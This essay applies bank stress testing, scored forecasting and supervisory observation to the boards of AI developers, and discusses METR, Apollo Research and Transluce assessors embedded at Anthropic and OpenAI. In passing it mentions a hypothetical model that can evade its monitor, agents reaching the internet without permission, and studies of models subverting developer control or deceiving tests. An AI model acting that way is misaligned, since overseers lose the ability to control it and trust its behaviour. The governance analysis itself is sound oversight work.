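A stress test checks whether an organisation could cope with conditions much worse than today's. Supervisors write a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimate each bank's losses under it. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its capital must be at least 4.5% of those assets. A $7 billion loss in the scenario would cut its ratio from 10% to 3%, so the bank has to raise more capital while times are still good.

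The Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies this way in early 2009. It estimated they could lose about $600 billion by the end of 2010, and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion of new capital. The published results helped calm investors, who had not known which banks were sound.

Later tests examined a bank's management as well as its capital. A bank's directors had to approve its plan for keeping enough capital, and the Federal Reserve could reject the plan because of how the bank had prepared it. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan, which stopped the bank from raising its dividend as planned. Citigroup's projected capital was above the minimum, but the Federal Reserve cited weaknesses in how the bank estimated losses across its global business. This is the most useful part of the precedent for judging boards, because Citigroup had enough capital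 but could not show that it understood its risks. The Federal Reserve has since stopped rejecting plans on such grounds.

Passing a test can also create false confidence. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies, passed their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took them over in 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator had not updated its model as mortgages changed, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Silicon Valley Bank would have faced its first supervisory stress test in 2024, a year after it failed. Even an earlier test might have missed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios at the time assumed low rates.

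Banks can also shape their business to suit a test they can predict. Partly for this reason, the Federal Reserve long kept details of its loss models secret, but in 2025 it proposed publishing them so that banks could challenge mistakes. Changing the scenario each year limits this problem even when the models are public.

### What an AI stress test would ask

An AI developer's directors could spend a day responding to a hypothetical crisis without help from management. For example, three weeks before a launch, an outside tester finds that the new model can evade its monitor. A rival releases a similar model that afternoon. The directors then learn that employees have been using the new model internally for two months.

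The examiner would ask who can stop the internal use that night and whether that person needs anyone's permission. The directors would also have to explain what evidence would let the launch proceed and what they would do if the chief executive disagreed with them. Answers such as "we would convene the committee" would earn little credit unless someone could name its members and say how quickly they could meet.

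The test should include the company's finances because they limit how long it can act cautiously. Suppose the company has $6 billion in cash and spends $1.5 billion a month, mostly on computing power it has promised to buy. If it had to withdraw its main product and lost nearly all its income, it would run out of money in about four months. A board that has never done this calculation may promise to stop for as long as necessary without knowing that the company can't afford to.

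AI developers have already taken part in a shared exercise, although it did not test directors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit, access to its most capable internal models. If the boards of these four companies received the same scenario in the same month, an observer could compare their answers directly, which real incidents at different companies don't allow.

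### Scoring what directors expect

Directors and managers can also state in advance how likely certain events are. Events that tend to precede a disaster are the most useful to forecast because they happen often enough to score the forecasts. Examples are a model reaching a danger threshold, a tester getting past a safeguard, and an agent going online without permission.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each event, one takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and then averages over all the events. Lower is better. Here is an invented example for one half-year:

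| Event | Manager | Director | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest cyber threshold | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| Outside testers get past a main safeguard | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | 10% | 30% | No |
| The company reports a serious incident to a regulator | 5% | 20% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.30** | **0.15** | |

The manager's first forecast alone adds 0.9², or 0.81, to the total before averaging. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the manager did worse than someone who knew nothing. Four events are far too few to judge anyone, but ten questions a quarter would give 40 forecasts a year.

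Forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. If a manager thinks an incident is 30% likely, their expected score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if they say so, 0.25 if they claim 10%, and 0.30 if they claim zero. There is evidence that the method works on sensitive subjects inside an organisation. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was underconfidence.

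Comparing directors' forecasts with managers' may be more useful for judging a board than either group's score alone. If managers forecast incidents much better than directors do, the directors are probably missing information that managers have. Identical forecasts, quarter after quarter, would suggest that the directors copy what managers tell them. If a director puts the chance of crossing a threshold at 40% and a manager puts it at 10%, they have a specific disagreement to discuss beforehand.

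Somebody independent has to decide what happened, preferably under rules written before the forecasts. Some questions would have had a clear answer, such as whether Astra would reach OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, but others would not. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If managers both make the forecasts and decide whether a threshold has been crossed, they can improve their scores without forecasting any better.

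### Questions that may never have an answer

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in time for the score to be useful. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Forecasters give their own probability but are rewarded for how closely they predict the typical answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If members of each group expect the other to think hard and honestly, their best strategy is to work out the most defensible answer.

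In one of their experiments, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid by an ordinary score on questions that did have answers. In another, two groups with good forecasting records separately made similar estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

A board could ask two separate panels how likely the company's next model is to cause a catastrophe, then compare the directors' answer with the panels' answers. But agreement does not prove accuracy, since both panels may share a mistake. And if one panel were made up of directors and the other of executives, both could do well by repeating the company's official view.

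Skill at forecasting common events may also fail to carry over to rare ones. If the true chance of disaster is 1% a year and a director says 0.1%, the director has underestimated the danger tenfold, but the error raises their expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. No realistic number of forecasts would reveal a difference that small.

Scored forecasts can show that directors understand what is happening at their company, but they can't show whose estimate of catastrophe is right. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. The forecasters had also given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that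 year. But when the institute later checked the short-term questions, it found no clear link between people's accuracy on them and how large they thought the long-term risks were.

### Supervisors who watch the board

Some evidence about a board can be gathered only by watching it meet. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began supervising the behaviour and culture of financial firms in 2011 and hired organisational psychologists for the work. The psychologists read a board's papers, survey and interview its members, and sit in on meetings. According to the bank's book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), they look at how a board reaches decisions, how its members communicate and lead, and what happens when somebody disagrees.

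Supervisors who observe a board meeting can notice things that minutes leave out, such as a chair who sums up before anyone has objected, or a director who falls silent after the chief executive sighs. They then discuss what they saw with the board and can ask it to change. The problems they have described include dominant chief executives and colleagues who rarely challenge them.

It is less clear how well this works. The published evidence is mainly cases described by the supervisors themselves, with no comparison between observed boards and similar unobserved ones. Directors may also ask more questions while a regulator is in the room. Still, a board that has never learned to argue may find it hard to do so convincingly for several hours, and observers can compare the meeting with what members say in private interviews.

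### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers began admitting outside observers in late 2026, but to study their models rather than their boards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

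That improves on earlier terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

Redactions have been a bigger problem where METR saw more. From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). To avoid helping rivals, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers have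 to rely on its judgment because they can't see much of the evidence behind it.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower assignments:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
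| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

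Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but a long one could keep a finding unpublished until after a launch.

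Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo Research is contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

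Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors establish it independently, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. An employee's account may be the only evidence that managers softened a warning to the board, so this rule would particularly obstruct an inquiry into oversight.

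### May an assessor examine the board?

No assignment announced at either company is to examine the directors. Amodei's original September pledge comes closest, since it included having assessors "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. That could cover a board's failure to act on a warning, but METR would need access to the directors' papers to find it.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a research nonprofit, involves directors as recipients of findings. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The SSC will receive the full, unredacted findings, including those on internal models that Transluce may not publish.

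This arrangement could become a test of the committee. If Transluce reports something serious, the directors will have a dated document that no executive has summarised, and they can't later claim that nobody told them. But the published terms don't give Transluce a right to learn what the SSC did with the report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI could let each assessor publish when the SSC received its report, when the committee replied, and whether any decision changed.

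### Assessors who depend on their hosts

An assessor that angers a company may lose its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and the company can withdraw any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors can order a bank to act, and the bank can't remove them.

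The OpenAI agreements contain some protection. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Goodfire looks less like an auditor, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

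METR's record is better than the objection would suggest. In May 2026, METR judged that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence from elsewhere, so the criticism caused Anthropic some embarrassment but did not stop a launch. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if an embedded assessor found a reason to stop a launch.

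Legal authority would allow somebody to test a board that did not want to be tested. It would not solve everything either, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal authority and still left 31 findings open. Every method described here for AI developers currently depends on the company's consent, and the boards most likely to refuse a planted finding or an observer are the ones that would do badly. If several developers accepted such tests and one declined without a good reason, the refusal would be evidence about its board.
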